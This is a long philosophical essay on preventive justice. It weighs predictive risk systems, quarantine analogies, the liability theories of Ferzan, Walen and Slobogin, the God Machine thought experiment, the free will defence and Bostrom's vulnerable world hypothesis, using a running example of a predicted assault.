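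Suppose a police force can visit only one man this week. Hale has a 60 per cent chance of attacking someone, and a visit would lower it to 55. Another man has a 30 per cent chance, and a visit would lower it to 5. If the police choose by risk, they will visit Hale, although visiting the other man would prevent five times as much expected violence.

The political philosopher Daniela Tafani, in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, builds on the critique by Wang and her colleagues and argues that predictive optimization is incompatible with the rule of law. She thinks that predicting a person's behaviour the way we predict when milk will go bad treats the person as a thing. She also argues that predictive optimization ends equality before the law, because officials treat people differently on the basis of labels unrelated to the case. In her view it ends legal certainty too, because people can't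 know in advance which of their characteristics will make them suspects. And because the systems need data about everyone, she says, they put all citizens under suspicion all the time. Tafani wants governments to ban such systems outright, which would go much further than the European Union's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone.

The comparison with milk assumes that anyone who predicts a choice must think of it as a mere event. Hieronymi's distinction between prediction and decision gives good reason to doubt this. Tafani also says that these systems don't work and that no technical fix will help. That is a claim about evidence, so it can't support a ban on a system that does work. Her argument from legal certainty is stronger because it doesn't depend on the systems making errors. It resembles Jorgensen's requirement that citizens be able to anticipate the predictors, although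 Jorgensen would allow predictions that meet this requirement.

### Predictions without errors

Suppose the system flags everyone who would attack if left alone and nobody else. The positive predictive value is then 1, so Chouldechova's formula gives a false positive rate of zero for both groups. The system would still flag more people in group A, but it would no longer flag anyone harmless.

The complaint about group statistics would also be much weaker. A system can't be right about every man if it uses only age and neighbourhood, because some men who share both will attack and others will stay at home. It would have to detect something that varies with what each man is going to do. If it did so reliably and not by luck, its forecasts would be sensitive, so it would not have flagged Hale if he had been going to stay at home. The officer would then be responding to something about Hale himself,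 even if neither of them could say what it was.

That last possibility matters to Jorgensen and Tafani. A perfect system might rely on a pattern that Hale could not have known about, so he would have had no warning before the police arrived. A defender could reply that Hale could have avoided them simply by not heading towards an attack. But ordinarily people have notice of what the law forbids, and the state acts only after they do it. Here the police would be acting before Hale had broken any rule he knew of.

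Perfect forecasts could also fail the counterfactual test. If unjust policies left some men poor and out of work, and this led them to violence, the system could be right about all of them only because of that injustice. Loi and colleagues would still want officials to be cautious about punishing these men and more willing to help them.

The police could use even a perfect system unfairly. If they ran it only in Hale's neighbourhood, everyone they detained there would otherwise have attacked someone, while equally dangerous men in richer districts stayed free. Running it everywhere would remove this unfairness but put the whole city under surveillance. The officer would still have to decide what to do about Hale, because a perfect forecast of what he will do if left alone doesn't show whether a phone call would be enough to stop him.

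## The view that prevention needs no desert

A traveller returns from a city where a deadly infection is spreading, and health officials confine her for three weeks. She has done nothing to deserve it and may not be infected, yet most people accept quarantine in such cases. Some defenders of preventive measures think the officer may act against Hale on the same basis. On this view, the fact that he has attacked nobody is no objection if the officer detains him to protect Ames and not to punish him. She still needs a justification, but the danger to Ames can be enough.

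### The quarantine argument

The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman compared dangerous people with carriers of disease in "On Incapacitating the Dangerous", and Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have since built the comparison into an alternative to punishment. The argument is that the state may confine a carrier when other people's safety requires it, because she is dangerous, whether or not she was to blame for catching the disease. Someone who is likely to commit serious violence is also dangerous, so the state may confine him under the same condition, whatever he deserves.

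Pereboom and Caruso especially need an argument for prevention that doesn't rely on desert. According to Clark's *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, Caruso thinks nobody deserves punishment, because nobody has ultimate control over their own character and desires. Caruso instead bases the power to confine dangerous people on the right of self-defence. Retributivists can use the argument too, since someone who believes that burglars deserve prison can also accept quarantine.

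The same reasoning limits what officials may do. If danger is their only justification, they may not impose burdens that do not reduce it. Caruso and Pereboom call this the principle of least infringement. The officer may not detain Hale if a guard at Ames's house would keep her safe. If nothing milder will work, the officer may hold him, but not in a squalid cell, because his discomfort would not make Ames safer. Officials must also review his case and release him once the danger has passed. According to *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Schoeman and the legal scholar Michael Corrado would also have the state pay compensation. Hale would lose a week for someone else's safety, so the public might owe him at least his lost wages. An ordinary police cell would not meet several of these conditions.

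As Clark describes it, Caruso's scheme is for people who have already broken the law. But the traveller broke no law, and in the quarantine argument a past crime matters only as evidence of danger. If a forecast were equally good evidence, officials would have no reason to wait for a crime.

One objection is that a carrier can infect people just by breathing near them, whereas Hale will attack Ames only if he decides to. Meyerson, who objected that preventive measures deny people the chance to choose differently, exempts the isolation of carriers for this reason. Morse also treats quarantine separately. However, Douglas points out that some carriers will infect others only if they choose to have unsafe sex or ignore a request to stay away from people. The traveller could stay at home alone for three weeks, so officials who lock her in are partly predicting that she would go out.

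This reply shows that quarantine can also involve predicting a choice, but it makes the officer's task harder. Many people would expect health officials to ask the traveller to stay at home before locking her in. If the cases are alike, the officer should first ask Hale to keep away from Ames.

### Comparing detention with quarantine

Douglas distinguishes the claim that preventive detention is typically worse than quarantine in at least one respect from the stronger claim that it is always worse in at least one respect. He examines six arguments for the stronger claim. Although he is writing about offenders who have served their punishment, he assumes for the sake of argument that they have lost none of the rights that people in quarantine have. His conclusions therefore bear on Hale too.

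Four of the arguments fail because the differences they rely on do not always exist. Quarantine may protect the public more, but during a pandemic officials may confine people who have had no close contact with anyone infected, while detaining an unreformed terrorist may prevent enormous harm. Telling a man that he is high-risk may make him more likely to offend, but housing a healthy traveller with infected people may give her the disease. A forecast of crime can carry a stigma, but so can a diagnosis of HIV. Criminal risk assessments fall heavily on disadvantaged people, and so does tuberculosis, which is more common among homeless people and prisoners.

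Many people hold that courts must never impose more hardship than an offender deserves, even if they don't think the purpose of punishment is to give people what they deserve. Preventive detention breaks this rule. But quarantine also imposes undeserved hardship, so critics of preventive detention have to explain why the rule applies to courts and not to health officials.

One explanation is that courts have the job of giving people what they deserve. Douglas replies that the rule is mainly meant to stop the state from punishing innocent people or imposing harsh sentences for minor wrongs. That reason holds even if punishment serves only to deter. Another explanation is that health officials are badly placed to judge what anyone deserves. He answers that they could assume the people they confine don't deserve it, which would nearly always be true. They also can't leave desert to the courts,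 because no court makes up for the undeserved hardship of quarantine.

Douglas finds no version of the sixth argument, the one from respect, that counts against every case of preventive detention. He concludes that detention is not always worse than quarantine. It may still be worse in most cases, but he leaves that question to people who study how states use the two measures.

Douglas's argument challenges anyone who rejects all undeserved confinement but accepts quarantine. A critic could reply that the rule about desert exists because criminal sentences condemn people, and condemning someone who doesn't deserve it is especially wrong. Health officials would then be exempt because they condemn nobody. The officer would be exempt only if she could detain Hale without condemning him.

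### Disguised punishment and confinement without end

Beyleveld and Brownsword doubt that calling a measure preventive lets officials avoid making an adverse moral judgment about the person restrained. When the state restrains a particular man because of his profile, it stops presuming that he will respect other people's rights. Beyleveld and Brownsword think this is the central wrong if the forecast is mistaken, even if his neighbours never hear about it. The traveller can be quite sure that nobody thinks less of her character, but Hale can't.

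The label also affects procedure. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, discusses Andrew Ashworth's charge that governments can avoid the presumption of innocence by imposing civil orders instead of prosecuting. A person under such an order may lose much of his freedom without the protections of a criminal trial. Decent conditions would make confinement less like punishment, but they wouldn't give Hale a fair hearing.

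Smilansky, by contrast, worries that confinement pleasant enough not to count as punishment would be "funishment" and would fail to deter. According to Clark, Caruso replies that Norway has comfortable prisons and low rates of violence and reoffending, but admits that it also has less poverty and better public services than the United States. The worry matters less for Hale, because the officer would not be detaining him to deter anyone, and Hale would still face an ordinary prison sentence if he attacked Ames after his release.

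It is harder to say when preventive detention should end. The traveller goes home when the incubation period is over, but Hale's quarrel with Ames could last for years, and while Hale is locked up he can't show how he would behave outside. Caruso accepts that the most dangerous people may need indefinite detention. In England and Wales, courts could impose indeterminate sentences for public protection, under which a prisoner served a minimum term, or tariff, and then stayed in prison until he was judged safe. More than 2,500 people were held well beyond their tariff, according to the foreword to a report by Jacobson and Hough (2010).

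Regular reviews don't necessarily solve the problem. Good Law Project's *When public protection turns Kafkaesque* describes a prisoner who could not read or write and so could not take a course required to lower their risk. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Hope in the shadow of risk* describes research finding that, under Scotland's Order for Lifelong Restriction, repeated risk assessments and delays wore away the hope prisoners needed to change. These people had all committed crimes, so the state had more reason to hold them than it has to hold Hale. But unlike a general risk score, the forecast about him covers a single week, which gives officials a date to release him unless they obtain another forecast.

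### People who start towards harm

Ferzan, who opposes punishing people for early steps towards a crime, thinks the state may still restrain some of them. She argues from the ethics of self-defence. Suppose an attacker points a gun at someone and says he will kill him. The victim may shoot first, and the attacker can't complain that his bullet might have missed or that he might have changed his mind. By choosing to threaten the victim, the attacker has made himself liable to defensive force, meaning that he has given up part of his right against it.

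Ferzan contrasts him with a man whom someone else pushes down a well. A person trapped at the bottom will die if the man lands on him, and can survive only by destroying the man with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether the trapped person may do this. If he may, it is because it would be unfair to expect him to put the falling man's life before his own, not because the falling man has given up any right.

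Like the falling man, the traveller in quarantine is a danger through no fault of her own. Ferzan wants a theory for people who resemble the attacker. She would let the state restrain someone who has either a culpable intention or a willingness to take an unjustifiable risk with other people's safety, and who has acted to further it. An official body would have to find that he planned to complete the crime, and Ferzan tentatively favours proof beyond reasonable doubt. An agency would then supervise him to prevent that particular crime, perhaps by limiting where he went, what he owned or whom he met. The supervision would end once someone showed that he had given up the intention.

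The state usually has more time than a man facing a gun, so it can't claim the same freedom to use force. Ferzan accepts this but maintains that someone who has started towards a crime no longer has a valid complaint against being stopped. This is easier to accept for the gunman than for a man who bought rope on Monday for an attack on Thursday. The second man has days to reconsider, during which an officer could talk to him. Ferzan's rule that supervision ends when the intention does partly answers this concern, although the man may find it hard to prove that he has changed his mind.

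The report on Hale doesn't establish that he intends to attack Ames, let alone that he has acted on such an intention. Detaining him on the report alone would be what Ferzan calls "pure prevention", which her theory of liability doesn't justify.

### People who have lost the benefit of the doubt

Walen allows preventive detention for a different group. He thinks people owe each other a presumption that they will act lawfully, but someone can forfeit it through past crimes. According to Slobogin's summary of the theory in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011), a person forfeits it by committing numerous felonies or one very serious crime. The state may then detain him to prevent another crime. Walen also makes exceptions for people with a duty to quarantine themselves and for people whom their home country can't police.

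Victor Tadros challenges the presumption with a hostel example that Walen discusses. On a cold night, a man known to be racist and violent asks for a bed. Most of the residents are black, and Jane, who decides whom to admit, has good reason to believe he might attack one of them. If she turns him away, he could become seriously ill. Tadros thinks it is permissible for her to turn him away because of what she predicts. He also thinks her decision is no harder to justify if the man is a responsible agent, since he could then have avoided being a threat by learning some self-control.

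Walen replies that Jane has a special duty to her residents, whereas a state owes as much concern to the person it detains as to his possible victims. He also suspects that the story depends on the man's past violence. He doubts that Jane could turn the man away as easily if the man were known for racist and violent opinions but had never acted on them. If readers share that doubt, the story supports the idea that people forfeit the presumption by what they have done.

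Ferzan and Walen therefore both argue that because of something a person did, he can no longer complain if others restrain him, but neither claims that he deserves to be restrained. For Ferzan, the act is a step towards the crime that the state wants to prevent, while for Walen it can be a crime that the person committed years ago. A critic of Walen might say that someone who has served his sentence has already been punished for that crime, and that losing the presumption is a further penalty.

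### Regulated prevention

Slobogin defends a larger role for prevention than either of them. He would let legislatures set broad sentence ranges and have experts decide, through regular risk assessments, how long each offender stays in prison. But he would also require an act before any preventive detention. He imagines a psychopath whose gang is determined to defend its territory. Even if officials were almost certain that the man would soon commit violence, Slobogin would not let them detain him until he had committed a crime or done something that made one obviously imminent.

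Slobogin's reason is legality, the principle that the law must state clearly what people can lose their liberty for. Without an act requirement, officials could detain people at whim. They could rely on age, which people can't change, or poverty, which they may be unable to escape. Even law-abiding citizens might start avoiding harmless situations that are statistically linked to crime. He criticizes Britain's antisocial behaviour orders on these grounds. A court could use one to forbid someone to drink or enter certain areas, and a person who disobeyed could receive a five-year sentence for something that was not otherwise a crime.

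Once a person has acted, Slobogin requires the restraint to be proportionate to the probability and seriousness of the harm. Officials must use the least drastic measure that will work and review it regularly. They must also offer treatment if it could shorten the person's confinement. Slobogin regards treatment as a form of compensation and agrees with the philosopher Richard Lippke that paying dangerous offenders is politically infeasible.

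He adds that the state may detain people outside the criminal justice system only if the threat of punishment is very unlikely to influence them. This covers enemy fighters and some people with psychosis or severe problems of impulse control. It also covers carriers of highly contagious diseases, because the threat of prison can't stop them from being contagious. That threat might well deter Hale, so Slobogin's theory offers a better reason for treating him differently from the traveller than the claim that only one of them has a choice.

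Slobogin's rules of evidence would trouble critics of statistical judgments. He would normally limit the government to tested statistical estimates when it seeks to confine someone, because he thinks that clinicians' opinions are less accurate and that jurors find them too persuasive. The person facing confinement could answer the statistics with a clinician's account of what makes him different, and only then could the government call its own clinician.

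In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Ashworth and Zedner propose similar restraining principles, meant to reconcile the state's duty to protect people with its duty to treat them justly. Beyleveld and Brownsword quote some of the values Ashworth and Zedner want the state to observe: respect for autonomy, fairness, equality, and the use of coercion only when justified and as a last resort. They connect these values with the presumption of innocence and the requirements of reasonable suspicion and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

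In *Review of Preventive justice*, Carvalho (2015) argues that the book largely extends the principles of punishment to prevention. He thinks this leads its authors to assume too readily that those principles work well for punishment itself. Their approach does not specify the level of risk at which the officer may detain Hale, but it requires her to justify detention by showing why talking to him, watching him or guarding Ames would not be enough.

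### A 30 per cent forecast

Suppose a system estimates a 30 per cent chance that Owen Carver will seriously injure someone within the next month. If the figure is accurate, 30 out of 100 men with the same forecast would attack someone and 70 would not. Detaining all 100 for the month could prevent 30 attacks, but the 70 harmless men would together spend 70 months needlessly confined, or about two months and ten days for each attack prevented.

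Many people would quarantine a traveller for a month if she had a 30 per cent chance of carrying a lethal infection, so anyone who accepts the quarantine argument will find it hard to say that Carver's risk is too low. But the officer must first consider whether a visit, an offer of help or an ankle monitor would reduce the danger enough.

Slobogin's principles permit much less on the same figure. He cites a survey in which American federal judges put the reasonable suspicion needed for a street stop at roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and he reads the case law as limiting such a stop to twenty minutes. For confinement he suggests a threshold of about 50 per cent, rising with the length of confinement. Even the street stop requires conduct suggesting that Carver is about to commit a crime, which a forecast covering a whole month doesn't provide.

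Ferzan and Walen think the answer depends more on what Carver has done. The table compares three versions of him, all with a forecast of 30 per cent. Buying a knife does not raise the forecast for one of them, perhaps because he is known for losing his nerve.

| | Nothing but the forecast | Intends an attack and has bought a knife for it | Has convictions for serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine argument | Up to a month in decent conditions, if nothing milder would work | The same | The same |
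| Slobogin | No detention | A stop of up to twenty minutes, if an attack looks imminent | Treatment or supervision as part of a sentence, but too little risk to prolong confinement |
| Ferzan | No restraint based on liability | Supervision until he gives up the plan | No restraint unless he starts towards a new crime |
| Walen | No detention unless an attack is imminent and there is no alternative | The same, though police may arrest him for an attempt | Possibly detention, if it is proportionate |

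Ferzan's result depends least on the predicted probability. If officials are sure that Carver intends an attack and bought the knife for it, he can't object that he had a 70 per cent chance of failing or backing out. If they have only the forecast, even a 95 per cent probability of an attack would not show that he had made himself liable.

When the officer has nothing but the forecast and no attack is imminent, only the quarantine argument justifies detaining Carver. If she relies on it, she has to hold him somewhere decent rather than in an ordinary cell, have someone review the case before the month is over and, if Schoeman and Corrado are right, pay him compensation.

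## The view that a capable predictor ought to intervene

Someone who accepts the quarantine argument thinks the officer may act against Hale, but Ames might say that the officer must. Suppose the officer reads the report on Monday and believes it. A phone call to Hale or a warning to Ames would probably prevent the attack, but the officer does nothing. On Thursday Hale stabs Ames, who survives and later learns about the report. Ames is entitled to ask why the officer didn't act, and "Hale had not yet done anything wrong" would be a poor answer.

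Her complaint doesn't depend on what Hale deserved. The officer foresaw a grave harm and could have stopped it with little burden on herself or Hale, so she needs a reason for having let it happen. The complaint is weaker if the forecast was doubtful, or if the only way to stop Hale was to lock him up for a year. It is strongest against a predictor that is almost never wrong and can intervene with almost no burden on anyone. Philosophers have imagined a machine like that, and they have argued for much longer about why a God with those powers would let people do evil.

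### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer that monitors every human being's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. It lets people deliberate and choose as they like until someone is about to decide on a grave wrong, or has just decided on one. If Hale were about to decide to attack Ames, the God Machine would make him change his mind or forget the idea. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, limit the machine to preventing acts such as murder, torture and rape. It would not stop petty theft or tax evasion. They doubt that anyone will ever build it, and use it to test whether people have good reasons for disliking the idea.

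Supporters of this view think people would lose little freedom, partly because the machine would prevent only a few kinds of act, all of which the law already forbids. They say nobody thinks that living under decent laws is slavery. They admit that the machine goes further than the law, because a person can break a law and risk punishment, but the machine would make murder impossible.

Defenders of intervention also argue that the machine takes nothing from people it never has to correct. This argument comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (Diéguez and Véliz, 2017) retells his example, in which Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black wants Smith dead and has arranged to manipulate Jones secretly if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible for the shooting because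 he did it for his own reasons. In the same way, a woman who decides against murder for her own reasons deserves as much credit as she would without the machine.

The bioethicist John Harris compared her to a man who is certainly not free to leave a room, though he doesn't know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu reply that he may still stay freely. Suppose he could get up and try the door but doesn't bother because he wants to stay anyway. It would be odd if whether he stayed freely depended on a lock he had freely chosen not to check.

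This defence covers only people who would have behaved well without the machine. Hale was about to decide on an attack, and the machine would make a different decision for him. Persson and Savulescu accept in *Enharrisment*, a short reply to Harris, that the God Machine undermines freedom. They say the machine might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being. The 2012 article similarly argues that any loss would be outweighed because "there are no victims suffering from serious crimes", in a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*. The case for the machine therefore rests mainly on what it would do for people like Ames.

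### The freedom to fall

Harris had already attacked Persson and Savulescu's broader proposal to strengthen people's moral motives with drugs or other biomedical means. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) takes its central idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris locates freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. If people could not do wrong, doing right would not be a choice, and there is "no virtue in doing what you must". He prefers education and law, which give people reasons to refrain from wrongdoing but leave it possible.

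He later called the God Machine horrific and complained that it would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from their smaller wrongs. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes two parents' cruelty to their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris adds that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not just happening to do no evil. He is right about Hale, who would deserve no praise for staying at home if the machine had changed his mind. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the wider worry that people could no longer justifiably praise themselves or anyone else for abstaining from grave wrongs. Since the machine works unnoticed, Hale could never be sure whether he had chosen to spare Ames or the machine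 had changed his mind.

But this is a loss to Hale, and preventing it would endanger Ames. Harris's position is awkward here, because he also thinks people are responsible for harms they could have prevented. He writes that letting something happen determines the state of the world as effectively as doing something. By that standard, anyone who could switch on the machine and refused would share responsibility for the murders that followed. Harris might accept this, since he thinks freedom is perhaps more precious than life and hopes he would have the courage to choose it over his own survival. However, if the officer stands by on Thursday, she risks Ames's life for Hale's freedom, and Ames has made no such choice.

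Diéguez and Véliz doubt that the freedom to fall matters so much. A well-brought-up person who would never seriously consider murder seems no less free than a murderer. Homicide became much rarer in Europe over several centuries as education, living standards and institutions improved, and they think it would be preposterous to conclude that Europeans had become less free. In these examples, people's own values or self-control keep them from wrongdoing. Diéguez and Véliz contrast these people with a "robotic" agent whose actions come directly from someone else's manipulation. Hale under the God Machine would be closer to the robotic agent.

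In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Robert Sparrow argues that everyone would lose freedom under the machine, including people it never corrected. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A machine that can remove the intention to murder could also remove the intention to join a protest, so Sparrow concludes that it dominates even people it leaves alone.

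Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review what the machine prevents. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would always be forbidden, and others always permitted. The machine would stop members of the assembly from voting to change either of these permanent lists. This arrangement might keep the machine from spreading into ordinary life. But a machine that can overrule legislators when they vote on its powers closely resembles the master in Pettit's example.

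### Why God might stand by

Persson and Savulescu are puzzled that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of an all-knowing God but not with the God Machine. God would also see into everyone's mind, and could stop a torturer but evidently doesn't. This raises what philosophers of religion call the problem of evil, the difficulty of explaining why people suffer at each other's hands if God is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good.

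The best-known answer is the free will defence, which holds that the freedom to do evil is valuable enough to be worth the evil that people do with it. Douglas notes in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that Harris's idea of the freedom to fall rests on a similar thought. The debate about God therefore bears on the officer too, because it is about whether a wrongdoer's freedom can justify allowing a harm that one foresees and could stop.

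In "The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence" (1978), the philosopher Steven Boër argued that the value of free will could explain why God permits evil decisions, but not why God permits their victims to suffer. God could let people choose as they wished and then use what Boër called "coincidence miracles" to prevent the intended harm. A murderer's gun might jam, or his poison might have lost its strength, but he would have chosen just as freely as a murderer whose gun fired.

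Defenders of God can reply that this works for one gun but not for every gun, because if God blocked every harmful result, he would remove the choices too. If weapons always failed against innocent people, everyone would eventually notice, and people can't seriously intend what they believe to be impossible. Hale could still hate Ames and wish her dead, but he could no longer decide to kill her. No one could decide to protect her either, since she would be in no danger.

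That reply gives a God or a machine some reason not to block every serious harm, though people would still have many smaller chances to be kind or cruel. It gives the officer almost no reason not to stop Hale, because other people's weapons would still work and nobody would conclude that murder had become impossible.

The philosopher James Sterba objects more directly to putting the attacker's freedom first. His *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) applies ethics and political philosophy to the problem of evil. He points out that a just state restricts the freedom of would-be attackers to protect the more important freedom of their victims. A God who allowed an assault out of respect for freedom would be putting the attacker's freedom to commit it above the victim's freedom from it. Sterba concludes that freedom, properly weighed, counts against permitting the worst wrongs.

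Reichenbach (2021), in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering*, replies that Sterba's principles, applied consistently, would require God to remove all evils, including natural ones. People would then have far fewer moral decisions to make and would lack the knowledge they need to make moral judgments. If nothing people did ever hurt anyone, they could hardly learn what hurts. Sterba can answer that he is concerned with significant and horrendous harms, so God could allow lesser ones. The dispute is then over whether any principle separates the harms God must prevent from those he may allow.

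Even if Reichenbach is right about God, his argument does not excuse the officer for failing to intervene. Many people who accept the free will defence also believe that the police should stop murders. They can hold both views because God would have to intervene everywhere, all the time, and might have reasons that no human being could know, while the officer has only one report to act on. If she told Ames that she had let the attack happen to preserve Hale's moral freedom, Ames would be right to be appalled.

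### Changing an intention, stopping an act or preventing its result

A duty to protect Ames doesn't settle how to protect her. The God Machine could change Hale's mind while he is at home. An officer could let him decide for himself and seize him on Ames's drive. Or Ames could wear a stab-proof vest, so that Hale strikes her but doesn't hurt her, much as in Boër's coincidence miracles.

Hale loses the most freedom if the machine changes his mind. He doesn't make the new decision, he can't resist it, and he never finds out that anything happened. If the officer seizes him on the drive, she takes away his freedom of movement, but the decision to go there was his, and he could have turned back until he arrived. He also knows what stopped him, so he can argue with her or feel ashamed. The vest only keeps him from succeeding, and nobody has a claim to succeed at stabbing someone.

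Changing Hale's mind also does the most damage to the moral worth of what he does. When the machine makes him stay at home, he gets no credit for it, and he may not even remember a wicked plan to regret. When the officer stops him, he may be as murderous as ever. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who has lost only his freedom of action can keep his immoral motives. But Hale then still has motives of his own to examine and perhaps give up, and a court can hold him answerable for the attempt.

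Concern for Hale's moral worth can also favour intervening. If he stabs at the vest, everything he does is his own, but he has also done something much worse than planning an attack. A friend who cared about his character would want to stop him long before that, preferably by talking him out of it. Talking also changes an intention, but Sparrow explains how it differs from the machine's interference by comparing moral education with biomedical manipulation. A teacher has to offer reasons that the pupil could accept, and the pupil can answer back and perhaps change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters a brain directly treats its owner as an object, even if the effect on the brain is the same. The machine's interference is therefore objectionable because it bypasses Hale's judgment, and the officer can try to change his intention without bypassing it.

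Defenders of the machine could reply that a brief change of mind would disrupt Hale's life much less than a week in a cell. He might well prefer it, and if he asked for it the objection would be much weaker, since Sparrow accepts that people may use drugs to control their own motives. But Ames has preferences too. Vests don't cover everything, and an officer may arrive on the drive too late. Ames tends to be in more danger under the methods that leave Hale more freedom, so the officer has to consider her interests as well as what Hale would lose.

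### Preventive policing for survival

The duty to intervene seems strongest when everyone is a potential victim. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use them even at great cost to themselves. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which preventive policing is limited, there is no effective global government, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

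Punishment would not protect a world in which a single successful attack could destroy a city, because some attackers would not fear being punished. States would have to intercept almost everyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom sketches an extreme system, the "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software screens the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a team to stop him. The officers would usually act after someone had begun preparing, so they could often point to a step towards a crime. But the tags would record everyone, including the great majority who never planned an attack.

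Persson and Savulescu had similarly argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective, because science was making it possible for a few malicious people to kill millions. Harris replied that nothing can ensure safety, and that a catastrophe may come from incompetence or bad luck as easily as from malice. This is a weaker objection to Bostrom's proposal, since his tags would also show a careless person handling a dangerous virus. Harris added that if a madman could destroy the world in an instant by setting off a doomsday machine, someone else could save it just as quickly by stopping him first. This supports preemption, but not altering everybody's motives.

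Bostrom concedes that such powers would be dangerous. A government could use them to crush dissent, and combined with a strong world government they could make a tyranny permanent, which would be another kind of catastrophe. He treats survival as a reason for much stronger preventive policing that must be weighed against these risks, and doesn't claim that states should build the panopticon now. Sparrow's criticism of moral enhancement also applies here. If people can't handle their existing technology responsibly, there is little reason to trust them with the means to control everyone else. Institutions strong enough to prevent abuse might also be able to deal with the original danger in other ways.

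None of this would justify making everyone in Hale's city wear a camera. Bostrom's argument depends on a harm so large that society could not survive one failure to prevent it. Hale's attack would be a disaster for Ames, but prison may still deter him, and a guard may still protect her.

### Less serious harms

Persson and Savulescu do not want the God Machine to prevent petty theft. They regard interfering with people's freedom as bad in itself, so only preventing a greater harm can justify it, and the theft of a sandwich is not harmful enough. They would let their elected assembly decide on a range of borderline acts, and they think the case for preventing one of these acts grows if people start committing it often. Critics may see this as open to the problem that Reichenbach raised for Sterba, since almost any minor wrong does a lot of harm if enough people commit it.

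The duty to intervene weakens as the harm becomes less serious, and it weakens faster for some methods than for others. Nobody owes a shopkeeper a machine that changes customers' minds, and few people would detain a man because he was probably going to steal a sandwich. But a shop assistant who sees him looking at the door might reasonably ask whether he needs help. If she didn't, she could tell the shopkeeper that she hadn't wanted to embarrass a customer over something so small, and he might accept that, whereas the officer could not give Ames the same explanation.

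## How well a person's choice can be known in advance

The duty to intervene is strongest for a predictor that is almost never wrong. One objection is that no such predictor could exist, because nobody can know what a free person will do. However good the evidence that Hale will attack Ames, Hale might choose not to, and if he couldn't choose otherwise, it would be unfair to blame him.

### Knowing what a free person will do

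Kaiserman separates two versions of this objection. On the first, nothing is yet true about what Hale will do on Thursday, so there is nothing to know. Kaiserman replies that if this disputed view is right, the question of prepunishment doesn't arise, because there is no future crime to punish. But the officer could still have a reason to guard Ames, because an attack only has to be likely enough, not certain. People who believe in an open future wear seat belts for the same reason.

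The second version accepts that there is a fact about what Algy, the habitual speeder, will do on Thursday, but denies that anyone can know it unless the laws of nature and the present state of the world determine it. If they don't, more than one future is possible, and in some of them Algy keeps to the limit. Ben the policeman would expect him to speed in all of them, so if Algy does speed, Ben seems to be right only by luck.

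Kaiserman replies that this standard would rule out most knowledge. Ben would also believe that he had hands if he were a brain in a vat, but only radical sceptics conclude that he doesn't know he has them. A popular alternative, which Pardo recommends to courts, is the safety test. Ben passes it if his belief could not easily have been false. A motorist who sees a real barn on an ordinary road knows that it is a barn, but he may not know this in a district full of painted barn fronts, where he could easily have been wrong.

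On this account, whether anyone can know a free choice in advance depends on how easily the person could have chosen differently. Kaiserman supposes that Algy has sped along the same road every day for twenty years and regards speeding as part of who he is. Algy could keep to the limit tomorrow, but he would have to be a very different man, so Ben can know that he won't. Kaiserman thinks such knowledge is common. He knows that a friend who cycles in good weather will cycle to work tomorrow. Another friend has said he will vote Liberal Democrat next week, and Kaiserman knows from this that he will.

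These examples show that freedom doesn't rule out foreknowledge, but they involve habits or settled plans. Hale has no comparable record of attacking Ames. Even if he is going to attack her, he could easily lose his nerve or quarrel with her by email instead. The officer's belief could therefore be true without being safe. This is a strong objection to punishing Hale in advance, since a court should know that the crime will happen before it punishes him, but a much weaker objection to a phone call, which needs only a fair probability.

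The philosopher Roy Sorensen thinks that even knowing someone will commit a crime would not justify a guilty verdict, because the crime must help to cause the verdict, and a future crime can't. Kaiserman finds this too strict. If a woman tells a friend that she means to kill someone and does so the next day, a court may rely on the friend's testimony, although the killing didn't cause it. Her intention explains both the testimony and the killing, and Thomson also accepts this kind of connection.

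### The person who does the opposite

Suppose the officer tells Hale what the system predicts, and he is determined to do the opposite. Any prediction she gives him about whether he will attack will then be false, even if she knows exactly how he will react. She can still predict his choice correctly if she keeps that prediction from him. For example, she could tell him that he will attack, then write "he will stay at home" on a card and seal it in an envelope, and the card would be correct.

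Few people are so contrary, and a forecast that gives a probability can allow for a milder reaction. Suppose Hale's chance of attacking would be 60 per cent if he heard that there was no risk, and 20 per cent if he heard that an attack was certain, with a steady decline in between. If the officer announces a probability p, the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.4p. Her announcement is accurate when

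p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so p = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43.

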